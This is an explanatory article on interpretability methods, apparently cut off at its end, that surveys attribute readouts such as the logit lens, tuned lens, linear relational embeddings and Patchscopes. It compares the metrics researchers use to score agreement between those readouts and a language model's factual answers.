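# Measuring agreement between internal attribute readouts and language model outputs

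## What is an attribute readout, and what can it agree with?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. To make each prediction, the network computes a series of intermediate vectors called hidden states. An attribute readout is a procedure that takes one hidden state and returns a ranked list of words, or a short text, as the attribute that the state is supposed to represent. For example, a readout might return "trumpet" from the hidden state that a model computes for the name Miles Davis.

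To check a readout, researchers usually ask the model which instrument Miles Davis plays. They repeat this for many people and kinds of fact, and count how often the readout and the model give the same word. The results vary widely. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) reports matches for 95 percent of athletes when the attribute is their sport, and for 5 percent of companies when it is the chief executive. A high match rate may or may not prove that the readout has found the information behind the model's answer, depending on how the matches came about.

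### From a name to an instrument

The Miles Davis example comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which writes a fact as a triple of subject (Miles Davis), relation (plays the instrument) and object (trumpet). The subject and relation become a prompt, "Miles Davis plays the", for the model to complete.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of this research, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Rare names are split into several tokens. For example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). For simplicity, we treat the Miles Davis prompt as four tokens, one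 per word.

The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, 28 in GPT-J). Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, and it is the only route by which the vector at "the" can pick up anything about "Davis". The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update is

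$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. The running sum at each position has the name residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers: whatever one layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer actively deletes it.

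After the last layer, $L$, the model takes the state at the final position $N$ (here the word "the"), normalises it, and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_N^{L})\right)$$

The multiplication gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The token with the highest probability is the model's answer, whether or not it is the correct one, "trumpet".

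### Why the last token of the name

Most attribute readouts use the subject state, which is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name ("Davis" in this case) at a chosen layer. They use this token partly because each position in a GPT-style model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. "Davis" is therefore the only position in the name with access to all of it. The vector at "Miles" has no input from "Davis", so it could belong to any Miles.

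Because of the same rule, the relation in "Miles Davis plays the" cannot influence the subject state, since it comes after the name. If a readout finds "trumpet" in that state, the model encoded it without being prompted about instruments. In other prompts, the relation can influence the subject state. It comes before the name in "The capital of France is", and Hernandez and colleagues place worked examples of the relation before the name, which also reveal it early.

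Experiments also support this choice. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing. The method adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model's prediction wrong, and then restores individual hidden states from the clean run to see which ones recover the correct answer. Restoring the state at the last subject token typically does this strongly, over a range of layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the procedure on four newer models and finds the same early site in all of them. Two of the four are diffusion models, which train with attention in both directions, so every token of the subject can attend to the whole subject. The one-way rule therefore cannot fully explain why the last token matters.

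Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to chosen parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the relation's tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. From this and further tests, they propose that recall happens in three steps. Early MLP sublayers add many facts about the subject to the subject state, the relation's words pass information to the final position, and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) then move the requested attribute from the subject state to the final position.

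This account may not fully apply to every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, find that in models based on Qwen, an open-weight family, the earliest attention sublayers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. The last token is also not always the decisive one. For Madame de Montesson, Meng and colleagues found that it was "Madame". The last token can also point to the wrong entity. When Rohweder and colleagues applied a readout to Rolf Thommessen, listed in their dataset as an actor, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm named Thommessen is known for its work on digital whistleblowing.

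### Reading without training

The older way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a probe. A researcher collects hidden states labeled with an attribute, such as the instrument a person plays, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the state. The classifier may learn to solve the task on its own, in which case its accuracy overstates what the network contains. Hernandez and colleagues cite this as a reason for avoiding probes.

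A training-free readout fits nothing to labelled attributes. Its ingredients are the model's own weights, the derivatives of its output with respect to a hidden state, or an extra run of the model. The simplest case is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state as if the remaining layers did not exist. Because the layers only ever add to the residual stream, the final state at any position is

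$$h_i^{L} = h_i^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}\right)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{\ell})\right)$$

The output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the most probable tokens are the readout. In practice, the readout at a subject state includes facts about the subject, even though the model's own prediction there concerns the next word of the sentence, such as "plays" after "Davis". When Geva and colleagues read the state of the pianist and composer Ferruccio Busoni at layer 22 of GPT-J, the high-ranking tokens included "music", "piano", "composition" and "violin". For the quarterback Joe Montana, they included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

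The logit lens is crude, however, because it assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption often fails. In two of the models tested, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave higher probabilities to some vocabulary items than the model's final output did. A word near the top of the list may therefore reflect the lens's bias and have little to do with the subject.

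Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) for each layer and applies it before the output step. Training needs no labelled attributes, but it optimises the lens to reproduce the model's final output distribution. This matters when agreement is used as evidence, because the lens was trained to agree with the output. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) repeats a related warning that a tuned lens can "skip ahead" past what the intermediate state represents to what the model will eventually output.

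Several other readouts avoid this kind of training:

- A linear relational embedding (LRE), the method of Hernandez and colleagues, is an affine map from subject states to output states for one relation, computed from the model's derivatives.
- The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, multiplies a hidden state by derivatives averaged over a broad sample of text.
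- The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues does the same with derivatives averaged over entities of one type, such as countries.
- A Patchscope, from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, inserts the hidden state into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text.

An LRE is training-free only to a degree. It needs a few example subjects from the relation (usually eight) and a search over layers for the best-scoring setting. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list it among the methods that need data in their comparison.

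### What to score a readout against

Suppose a readout returns "trumpet" for Miles Davis. There are three things a researcher could compare that with.

The gold object is the answer that the dataset lists as correct. The model's answer is the token that the full model ranks first for the prompt. These two targets are the same for Miles Davis and a competent model, but they differ when the model is wrong. Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, for both the capital and the largest city of countries where the two differ. For the Philippines, the model answered Manila, the capital, both times, but the largest city is Quezon City. It made the same kind of error for Ecuador and Malta.

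Suppose two readouts of the state for "Philippines" both target the largest city. One returns Manila, which is the model's answer, and the other returns Quezon City, which is the gold object. The second readout scores higher against the gold object, but if the purpose is to learn what the model computes, the first should get credit for reproducing the model's mistake. A score against the gold object depends both on whether the readout follows the model and on whether the model is right.

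Many published evaluations avoid this issue by keeping only facts that the model gets right. Geva and colleagues do this, as do Hernandez and colleagues, who kept 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples for GPT-J. In such a sample, the model's answer and the correct answer are the same. The filter prevents facts the model gets wrong from lowering the score, but it also removes the cases that could best distinguish a readout that tracks the model's output from one that only recovers correct facts.

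The remaining target is the model's answer after an intervention, in which the researcher changes the subject state and lets the rest of the model run. Hernandez and colleagues use their LRE to calculate the change to the Miles Davis state that should make the model treat him like Cat Stevens, apply it, and check whether the answer becomes "guitar". This tests a prediction about what the model would do if the subject state were different, which the other two targets do not test.

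### Faithfulness in two senses

The word that researchers use for success here is faithfulness, and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the broad sense of faithfulness. An interpretation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation looks to people. "Trumpet" is a highly plausible readout for Miles Davis, whether or not it is faithful. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels, because wrong predictions need interpreting as much as right ones. An attribute readout is faithful in this broad sense if it reports information that the model actually uses to produce its answer.

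In the LRE literature, faithfulness is a match rate, which Hernandez and colleagues define as how often the LRE's top token equals the full model's top token. Rohweder and colleagues follow them, specifying that the comparison is with the model's prediction and "not the gold object". This is a sensible quantity to measure, but calling it agreement would cause less confusion. The published score is best called by its full name, LRE faithfulness, to distinguish it from the broad property of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had already used a separate word, fidelity, for the degree to which an explanation mimics a model's decisions.

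Jacovi and Goldberg also make explicit the assumption that would connect the two senses: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If the same reasoning always gives the same predictions, then a readout that predicts differently from the model cannot reflect its reasoning, so low agreement is evidence against faithfulness. Arguing from high agreement to faithfulness requires the converse, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. This is much harder to believe, since two students can give identical answers when one has worked them out and the other has memorised them. Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as one that existing work relies on, and leave the discussion of its validity to others.

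Any interpretation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps varying by task or by region of the input space, instead of requiring a yes or no answer. For readouts, it seems right to measure faithfulness separately for each relation, since a readout might be faithful for instruments but useless for chief executives.

### Why a readout and an answer might match

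Hernandez and colleagues show that an LRE often matches the model, but they note that the encodings it finds might be "correlative rather than causal", which is the central worry about their method. A match can arise in at least three ways.

One possible reason for agreement is that the information in the readout produces the answer. The subject state for Miles Davis contains information that means "trumpet", later layers carry it to the final position, and the readout detects the same information. Altering that information should change the answer. In this case, the readout is faithful in the broad sense.

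The readout and the output may also agree because both depend on the input. The model computes the subject state and everything else about Miles Davis from his name, so "trumpet" could be readable from the state while the model reaches the answer by a different route. One plausible route is through attention heads that Geva and colleagues found, whose own weights encode links between subjects and attributes. Such a head might need only enough of the subject state to identify Miles Davis, and its weights could then supply "trumpet". A readout could therefore match the model on every musician in the dataset while decoding information that plays no part in the answer.

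Finally, the readout and the model may both favour common answers. When asked where each of 91 people went to university, the model that Rohweder and colleagues studied began its answer with the token "University" for 54 of them. A readout that always returned "University", regardless of the hidden state, would agree with the model's first token 59 percent of the time.

The match rate rises by the same amount in all three cases, and a single score can combine them. Those 54 matches could come from the default while the readout still tracks the model properly on some of the other 37 people, but the overall percentage would barely show it.

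## How is a match between readout and output scored?

A readout returns a ranked list of tokens and the model gives one answer, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a match. If the readout for Miles Davis ranks "jazz" first and "trumpet" second, and the model answers "trumpet", the result is a failure under one common scoring rule and a success under another. The choice of rule can also change which of two readouts scores better.

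For each of the $n$ subjects $s$, the model gives every token $v$ a probability $p_s(v)$, and the readout gives it a probability $q_s(v)$. The model's answer $y_s$ is the token with the highest $p_s$. Its rank $r_s$ is its position when tokens are sorted by $q_s$, with rank 1 for the highest.

### Scores from the rank of the model's answer

Top-1 agreement, also known as precision@1, is the share of subjects for which the readout ranks the model's answer first. LRE faithfulness is a score of this kind. Top-k agreement accepts any of the first $k$ places:

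$$\text{top-}k\ \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}[r_s \le k]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose readout A ranks the model's answer 1, 1, 2, 4 and 30 for five subjects, and readout B ranks it 1, 1, 1, 40 and 200 for the same five.

| Score | Readout A | Readout B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Top-3 agreement | 0.6 | 0.6 |
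| Top-5 agreement | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Median rank (lower is better) | 2 | 1 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mean log₁₀ rank (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.78 |

B is ahead at $k = 1$, the two tie at $k = 3$, and A is ahead at $k = 5$. B is exactly right more often, but its misses are worse. A researcher who reports results for only one value of $k$ could present either as the better readout.

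Top-k agreement treats every rank beyond $k$ alike. If A's worst rank were 30,000 instead of 30, its median rank and its top-k scores in the table would not change. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages $1/r_s$, would fall only from 0.557 to 0.550, because the first few ranks contribute nearly all of its value. The mean log rank would more than double, to 1.08.

Rohweder and colleagues use a median log rank with the sign reversed, so that higher is better:

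$$A_r = -\,\mathrm{median}_s\,\log_{10} r_s$$

For their entity lens, the score is −0.48 (a median rank of about 3) when the relation is a city's country and −4.50 (a median rank of about 32,000) when it is a company's chief executive. A log rank is useful for weak readouts because it distinguishes a typical rank of 300 from one of 30,000, while top-5 agreement may be close to zero for both.

A readout can rank the output's tokens well on average yet place almost none of them near the top. *REVEAL* (2026) scores readouts from two open models, Qwen and GPT-OSS, against the content tokens of recorded responses to 1,303 tasks. One score, V, reflects the tokens' average rank, and the other is the share of them that reach the readout's top 50. GPT-OSS's early layers had a higher V than Qwen's late layers (0.710 against 0.635), but only 0.0245 percent of the tokens reached the top 50, against 1.4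 percent for Qwen. GPT-OSS's share was no better than chance, since a random ordering of its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens would put about 0.025 percent of the content tokens in the top 50.

### Scores from the model's probabilities

The scores so far use only the model's most probable answer. A readout of "horn" gets no credit at top-1 even if the model gives "horn" a probability of 0.40 and "trumpet" 0.41.

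One remedy is precision@k, which *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) defines as the share of cases in which the readout's first token is among the model's top $k$. This is the reverse of top-k agreement as defined above, and the two are the same only at $k = 1$. Suppose the readout's list begins "jazz", "trumpet", "music", and the model's begins "trumpet", "horn", "piano". This is a success under top-3 agreement, because "trumpet" is in the readout's first three, but a failure under precision@3, because "jazz" is not in the model's first three. Both conventions are in use. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), for example, uses top-3 agreement, counting a logit lens readout as correct if its top three tokens contain the model's first choice.

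The value of $k$ matters just as much in this direction. Yom Din and colleagues fitted linear maps from the intermediate states of a 48-layer GPT-2 to its final states. For early layers, the same maps had a precision of 28 to 45 percent at $k = 1$, 52 to 74 percent at $k = 5$, and 62 to 82 percent at $k = 10$.

They also report surprisal, which replaces the cut-off at $k$ with the probability that the model gives to the readout's first token, $\hat{y}_s$:

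$$\text{surprisal} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_s \log p_s(\hat{y}_s)$$

Suppose the model gives "trumpet" a probability of 0.6, "horn" 0.2 and "piano" 0.01. With natural logarithms, a readout that answers "trumpet" has a surprisal of 0.51, "horn" 1.61 and "piano" 4.61, so the near miss "horn" is penalized less than "piano". The score depends only on the readout's top answer, not on its lower-ranked answers or its confidence. Even a readout that always matches the model has a surprisal above zero unless the model is certain, so surprisals can be compared fairly only on the same model and prompts.

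The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_s \,\|\, q_s) = \sum_v p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{q_s(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero only if the model's and the readout's distributions are identical, and it gives the most weight to tokens with high probability under the model. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens is biased toward some vocabulary items. Unlike top-1 agreement, KL divergence registers this bias even when it is too small to change the readout's most likely token. But a low divergence does not guarantee that the model and the readout have the same most likely token. If the model gives "trumpet" 0.51 and "guitar" 0.49 and the readout reverses the two, the divergence is only 0.0008. The divergence can also be high when the most likely token is the same. If the model gives "trumpet" 0.9, and the readout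 gives it 0.1 and spreads the rest so thinly that no other token reaches 0.1, the divergence is about 1.8.

Two trained lenses can score almost equally well on KL divergence and still give different attributes for the same state. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* compares two lenses for GPT-2 Small that have the same number of parameters but a different internal form. Their average divergences from the model's output are 0.543 and 0.539, but they agree with each other on the first token only 79 percent of the time. In the other 21 percent, at least one of them must disagree with the model.

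The overlap of two top-k lists is a compromise between one token and the whole vocabulary. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares one model's outputs under training and inference code, defines it in the same way as the lens literature does:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\bigl|\mathrm{Top}_k(p_s) \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(q_s)\bigr|$$

The order within the lists does not affect the score, so at $k = 5$ a readout can score 0.8 even if the one token it misses is the model's answer. The size of the vocabulary also limits which $k$ is sensible. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies lenses to protein models, whose vocabulary is little more than the amino-acid alphabet, and therefore uses $k = 1$. A top-5 list would cover about a quarter of the 20 standard amino acids.

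Several papers report both list overlap and KL divergence. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied the logit lens to each layer of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. KL divergence began to fall and top-5 overlap began to rise at about the same point, near the middle of the network. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports both scores for the Qwen-2.5 family. When the two scores change together, either one leads to the same conclusion about where the output takes shape.

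### Finding the answer in generated text

A Patchscope can return a sentence, in which the attribute need not come first. "A famous jazz musician who played the trumpet" is a good readout for Miles Davis, but it would fail a first-token test. For attributes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore count a success if the object $o_s$ appears anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens, $g_s$:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s \mathbf{1}[\,o_s \text{ appears in } g_s\,]$$

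The object here is the gold object, but they keep a fact only if that object also appears in the model's 20-token continuation of the ordinary prompt.

Containment counts a match whenever the text mentions the object, whatever it says about it. "He never played the trumpet" would count, as would a list of six instruments that includes the trumpet. A plain string match would also find "Niger" in "Nigeria". A longer text is more likely to include the right word, so a containment rate is not comparable with top-1 agreement, which allows a single one-token attempt.

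### An early comparison of three readouts

Before turning to attributes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used precision@1 and surprisal to test how early the model's next-token prediction becomes readable. They cut passages from the Pile, a large text collection, at random points and read the hidden state at the last position. The target was the token the full model ranked first. They used 10,000 passages to fit the readouts that needed fitting and 2,000 for evaluation. They tested four models, LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J and Pythia 12B.

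The first readout was the logit lens. The second was a version of the tuned lens with an affine map fitted by least squares to reproduce the final hidden state. The third was a Patchscope with a token-identity prompt, which lists random tokens that each map to themselves ("cat → cat; 7 → 7; ...") and ends in a placeholder. This Patchscope replaced the placeholder's state with the state under study, at the same layer, and the model then continued the prompt. If the pattern works, the model outputs the token that the state represents.

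From layer 10 upward, the token-identity Patchscope had the best precision@1 and surprisal in all four models, with a gain of up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, all three methods did poorly, though the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

The two scores rank the readouts in the same order, so the Patchscope's advantage does not come from counting near misses as failures. But both lenses skip the remaining layers, while the Patchscope runs them on the inserted state, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. Its high precision therefore shows that the state and the later layers together can produce the prediction without the original context, but not that the prediction was already complete in the state. The comparison may also understate the tuned lens's performance, because Belrose and colleagues train theirs to match the output distribution, not the final hidden state.

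### Choices that move the score before any comparison

Scoring only the facts that the model gets right changes which facts the percentage describes, and the size of this change varies widely between relations. Hernandez and colleagues kept about 798 of 947 landmarks when asking GPT-J for the continent, but only about 183 of 994 people when asking for the mother. Rohweder and colleagues scored every row of a relation. LRE faithfulness for mothers is 0.14 in the first paper and 0.07 in the second, but the papers used different models, and the first figure covers only people whose mothers the model named correctly.

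Testing only positions where the model predicted the next token correctly probably raises agreement too, because models tend to be more confident when they are right. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a prompt to reveal, from a single GPT-J state, the token after the next one. This readout was correct 26 percent of the time when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent, and 95 percent of the time when that confidence was above 90 percent. All the samples came from positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the averages probably include more easy cases than ordinary text would.

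**Scoring only the first token.** Hernandez and colleagues and Rohweder and colleagues compare only the first token of each answer, which is simple but can overstate or understate agreement. When Rohweder and colleagues first scored presidents' birth and election years, LRE faithfulness was 1.000 for both. The tokenizer had split " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the score measured only whether the LRE and the model agreed on the space. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

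Their tests with cities contain the opposite error. The answer "Delhi" counts as a miss because the gold object, New Delhi, begins with "New", and "Sao" does not match "São". But a bare "N" counts as a hit for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. When answers share an uninformative first word, such as "University", a match on that word does not identify the institution.

**Counting a success if any layer matches.** Suppose that a readout has a 5 percent chance of hitting the answer by luck at each of 32 layers. If the layers were independent, the probability of at least one hit would be

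$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{32} \approx 0.81$$

If a match at any layer counts as right, a readout that is wrong 95 percent of the time at each of 32 independent layers would be scored as right for 81 percent of subjects. Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the state it receives, so a chance match at one layer is likely to recur at the next. If the 32 layers formed eight independent blocks of four, with identical results within each block, the figure would be 34 percent. If all 32 layers always gave the same result, it would be 5 percent. Positive dependence therefore reduces the inflation, but the any-layer rate can never be lower than the rate at the best single layer.

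Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a rule of this type. In their attribute test on GPT-J, a Patchscope succeeds if inserting the state at any of the 28 target layers produces a text containing the object, while the trained probe they compare it with makes one prediction per source layer. In another test, with questions that require two facts in sequence, the Patchscope succeeds if any pair of source and target layers works. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, which gives 1,600 pairs. The Patchscope reached 50 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for ordinary generation, which had only one attempt per question.

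Choosing one best layer for a whole relation is a milder form of the same problem. Rohweder and colleagues try 36 combinations of layer and scaling factor for each LRE and choose the best one using the same subjects they then score. They note that the result is an in-sample estimate.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) averages its score over a band of layers instead of using the any-layer rule. It tests whether a model that adopts other agents' wrong answer still represents the entity it started from. Each layer scores 1 if that entity is in the readout's top 100 and 0 otherwise, minus the same quantity for a control entity. The band is fixed in advance and leaves out the last layer, where the readout is the model's output. An entity's rank is the best rank among its content words, which gives it several chances to reach the top 100. The control entity has the same kind of advantage, so the subtraction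 removes much of it.

### Which score fits which claim

Top-1 agreement with the model's answer is the natural score for testing whether a readout predicts what the model will say, and surprisal measures how bad the misses are. Testing whether a readout reproduces the model's uncertainty between answers requires KL divergence.

A claim that an attribute is available in the subject state needs a different scoring rule. The state for Miles Davis may encode his instrument, genre and nationality, and they cannot all rank first. A readout such as the logit lens does not select for the attribute the prompt will ask for, so it is reasonable to give it credit for ranking "trumpet" fourth, behind "jazz". Top-k agreement, with $k$ fixed in advance, or a log rank would suit this claim. An LRE is specific to one relation, so there is less reason to accept a rank below first for "trumpet".

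None of these rules can show that the model uses the attribute to produce its answer, because they all compare two outputs from an unchanged model.

Agreement with the final answer can be the wrong target. When asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, a model may first represent Peru and then the sol. A readout that returns "Peru" from a middle layer would be informative, but it would score zero against the model's answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts of this kind, which would give it a higher score.

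*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses two scores for the Jacobian lens. The score for next-token prediction is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the end of the network, in which the next token ranks first. A lucky match in an early layer adds nothing to this score unless every later layer matches too. The score for intermediate concepts is the number of combinations of layer and position at which a concept such as "Peru" ranks in the top ten. This second score is called "recall rate" but is a raw count, so it can grow with prompt length and model depth, and it is only comparable between readouts of the same model on the same prompts.

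## What do attributes rate and extraction rate measure?

Geva and colleagues introduced two scores that work differently from those above. The attributes rate counts how many of the top-ranked words in a subject state are associated with the subject, regardless of the model's answer. The extraction rate measures how often a single sublayer's output at the final position points to the token the model then produces. Its calculation doesn't involve the subject state.

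They computed both rates on prompts from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of factual statements. They kept only the prompts that each model completes correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. The scores support their three-step account of recall, in which early MLPs add facts to the subject state and later attention heads extract the one that completes the prompt.

### Counting words associated with the subject

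The logit lens turns a subject state into a ranked list of tokens, some of which may be attributes of the subject. Human raters often disagree about how related two words are, so Geva and colleagues automated the decision about which tokens count as attributes. For each subject, they used BM25, a standard keyword search method, to retrieve 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They kept those with the subject's exact name in the text or in the title of the page or section, which left between 50 and 60 per subject on average. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, very common words such as "the", and tokens shorter than three characters. The remaining tokens form the subject's attribute list, $A_s$, which has about 1,154 entries for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J.

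The attributes rate is the share of the state's top 50 tokens that are on this list:

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{\left|\mathrm{Top}_{50}(h_s^{\ell}) \cap A_s\right|}{50}$$

where $h_s^{\ell}$ is the subject state at layer $\ell$. In both models, the rate rises through the layers and comes close to 50 percent. From the middle layers upward, it is well above the rate at the first token of the name, at the token after the name, and at the final position.

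Random tokens are a weak baseline for the attributes rate, because a token can be on the attribute list without being an attribute of the subject. A list of 1,154 tokens covers about 2.3 percent of GPT-2's vocabulary, so 50 random tokens would contain about one hit, and a rate of 50 percent is very high by comparison. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which would count as hits if any of the retrieved paragraphs mentioned them. For the iPod Classic, the top tokens include "iPod", which very probably counts as an attribute because every paragraph behind the list has the product's name in its text or title. For the hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-J's top tokens include "National", "Award" and "career", which would suit almost any athlete. Scoring Messier's state against another hockey player's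 list would show how much of the rate is specific to him.

Some of the association is also present before the first layer runs. When Geva and colleagues applied the same test to the name's token embeddings, the best token in each name scored 19.3 percent on average in GPT-2 and 28.6 percent in GPT-J. The mean of a name's token embeddings scored only 4.1 and 11.5 percent.

To find out which sublayers add the rest, they removed updates to the last subject token over ten consecutive layers and measured the rate again at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early MLP updates lowered the rate by about 88 percent on average, which is equivalent to a drop from 50 percent to 6 percent. Removing attention updates lowered it by less than 30 percent. This is causal evidence that early MLPs are needed for the associated words to appear in the subject state. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needs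 those words to answer the prompt, because it didn't measure the effect on the answer.

The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, so the rate could rise with depth because the lens improves, even if the content of the state stays the same. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still grows in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

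The main limitation of the attributes rate for measuring agreement is that it doesn't depend on the model's answer. Suppose that half of the top 50 tokens for Miles Davis are words such as "jazz", "album" and "quintet". The rate is 50 percent whether "trumpet" ranks third or three-thousandth, and whether the model answers "trumpet" or "piano". It is also the same whether the question is about his instrument or his mother. Whether a high attributes rate goes with high LRE faithfulness therefore has to be tested.

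### Finding the answer in a single update

The extraction rate looks at the final position, "the" in "Miles Davis plays the". At each layer, the attention sublayer adds a vector $a_N^{\ell}$ to the state there. Geva and colleagues multiply this vector by the unembedding matrix and check whether its top token is the model's answer, $y$:

$$\arg\max_v \left(W_U\,a_N^{\ell}\right)_v = y$$

If it is, they call the match an extraction event. They run the same test on the MLP's update, $m_N^{\ell}$. The logit lens would use the full residual stream at that position, whereas this test uses only one sublayer's contribution to it.

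In GPT-2, attention had an extraction event in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of prompts, and the MLPs did for 31.3 percent. The figures for GPT-J were 76.7 and 41 percent. Because a match in any layer counts, GPT-2 has 48 chances per prompt. Attention in GPT-2 matched in 2.15 layers per prompt on average, so the average layer matched on about 4.5 percent of prompts. The matches are concentrated in the upper layers, in the same range where blocking attention to the subject damages the prediction most.

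Geva and colleagues tested whether attention simply copies a word that already ranks first in the subject state. At each extraction event, they looked up the answer's rank in the subject state and found an average of 999.5, compared with a rank of 1 in the attention update. They conclude that attention promotes the answer over many other candidates. The average does show that the answer wasn't always ranked first, but it is weak evidence about the typical rank, because a few very bad ranks can dominate a mean. If the answer ranked 10th in 97 cases out of 100 and 33,000th in the other three, the mean would also be about 1,000. A median or a log rank would have been more informative.

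### Blocking and replacing the subject

Geva and colleagues tested where the matches come from by again blocking attention from the final position, a method they call attention knockout. The table gives the share of prompts with an attention extraction event under different blocks.

| What the final position cannot attend to | GPT-2 (%) | GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
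| All subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| All other tokens, including itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| The last subject token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| Itself | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| Everything except the first token of the prompt | 0 | 0 |

Blocking the subject more than halves the rate in both models, as the three-step account predicts. But almost every block lowers the rate a great deal. In GPT-2, stopping the final position from attending to itself lowers the rate by 29 points, even though that position can still attend directly to the subject. Some of the loss may therefore come from disturbing the model in general. For example, Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token of a prompt harms the prediction whatever that token is, and in many prompts it belongs to the subject. When they left the first token unblocked, blocking the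 subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 40 percent instead of up to 60 percent.

The remaining 30.2 percent is also hard to interpret. It could reflect answers that the model gives without using the subject, or subject information that arrives indirectly. For example, in "Miles Davis plays the", the word "plays" can attend to "Davis", and the final position can still attend to "plays".

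In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues kept the attention connections but changed the information passing through them. They took the states at the subject's tokens from an early layer, such as layer 1 or 5, and fed them to the attention sublayers of all later layers. This lowered GPT-2's extraction rate by up to 50 percent, while doing the same to the other tokens had a weaker effect. Of the paper's tests, this one is the most directly relevant to attribute readouts, because it links what the layers add to the subject state to the appearance of the answer at the final position. Still, many extraction events occurred even with the early states. In those cases, attention could produce the answer from a much less processed subject state, perhaps one that does little more than identify the subject.

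### Comparing a part with the whole

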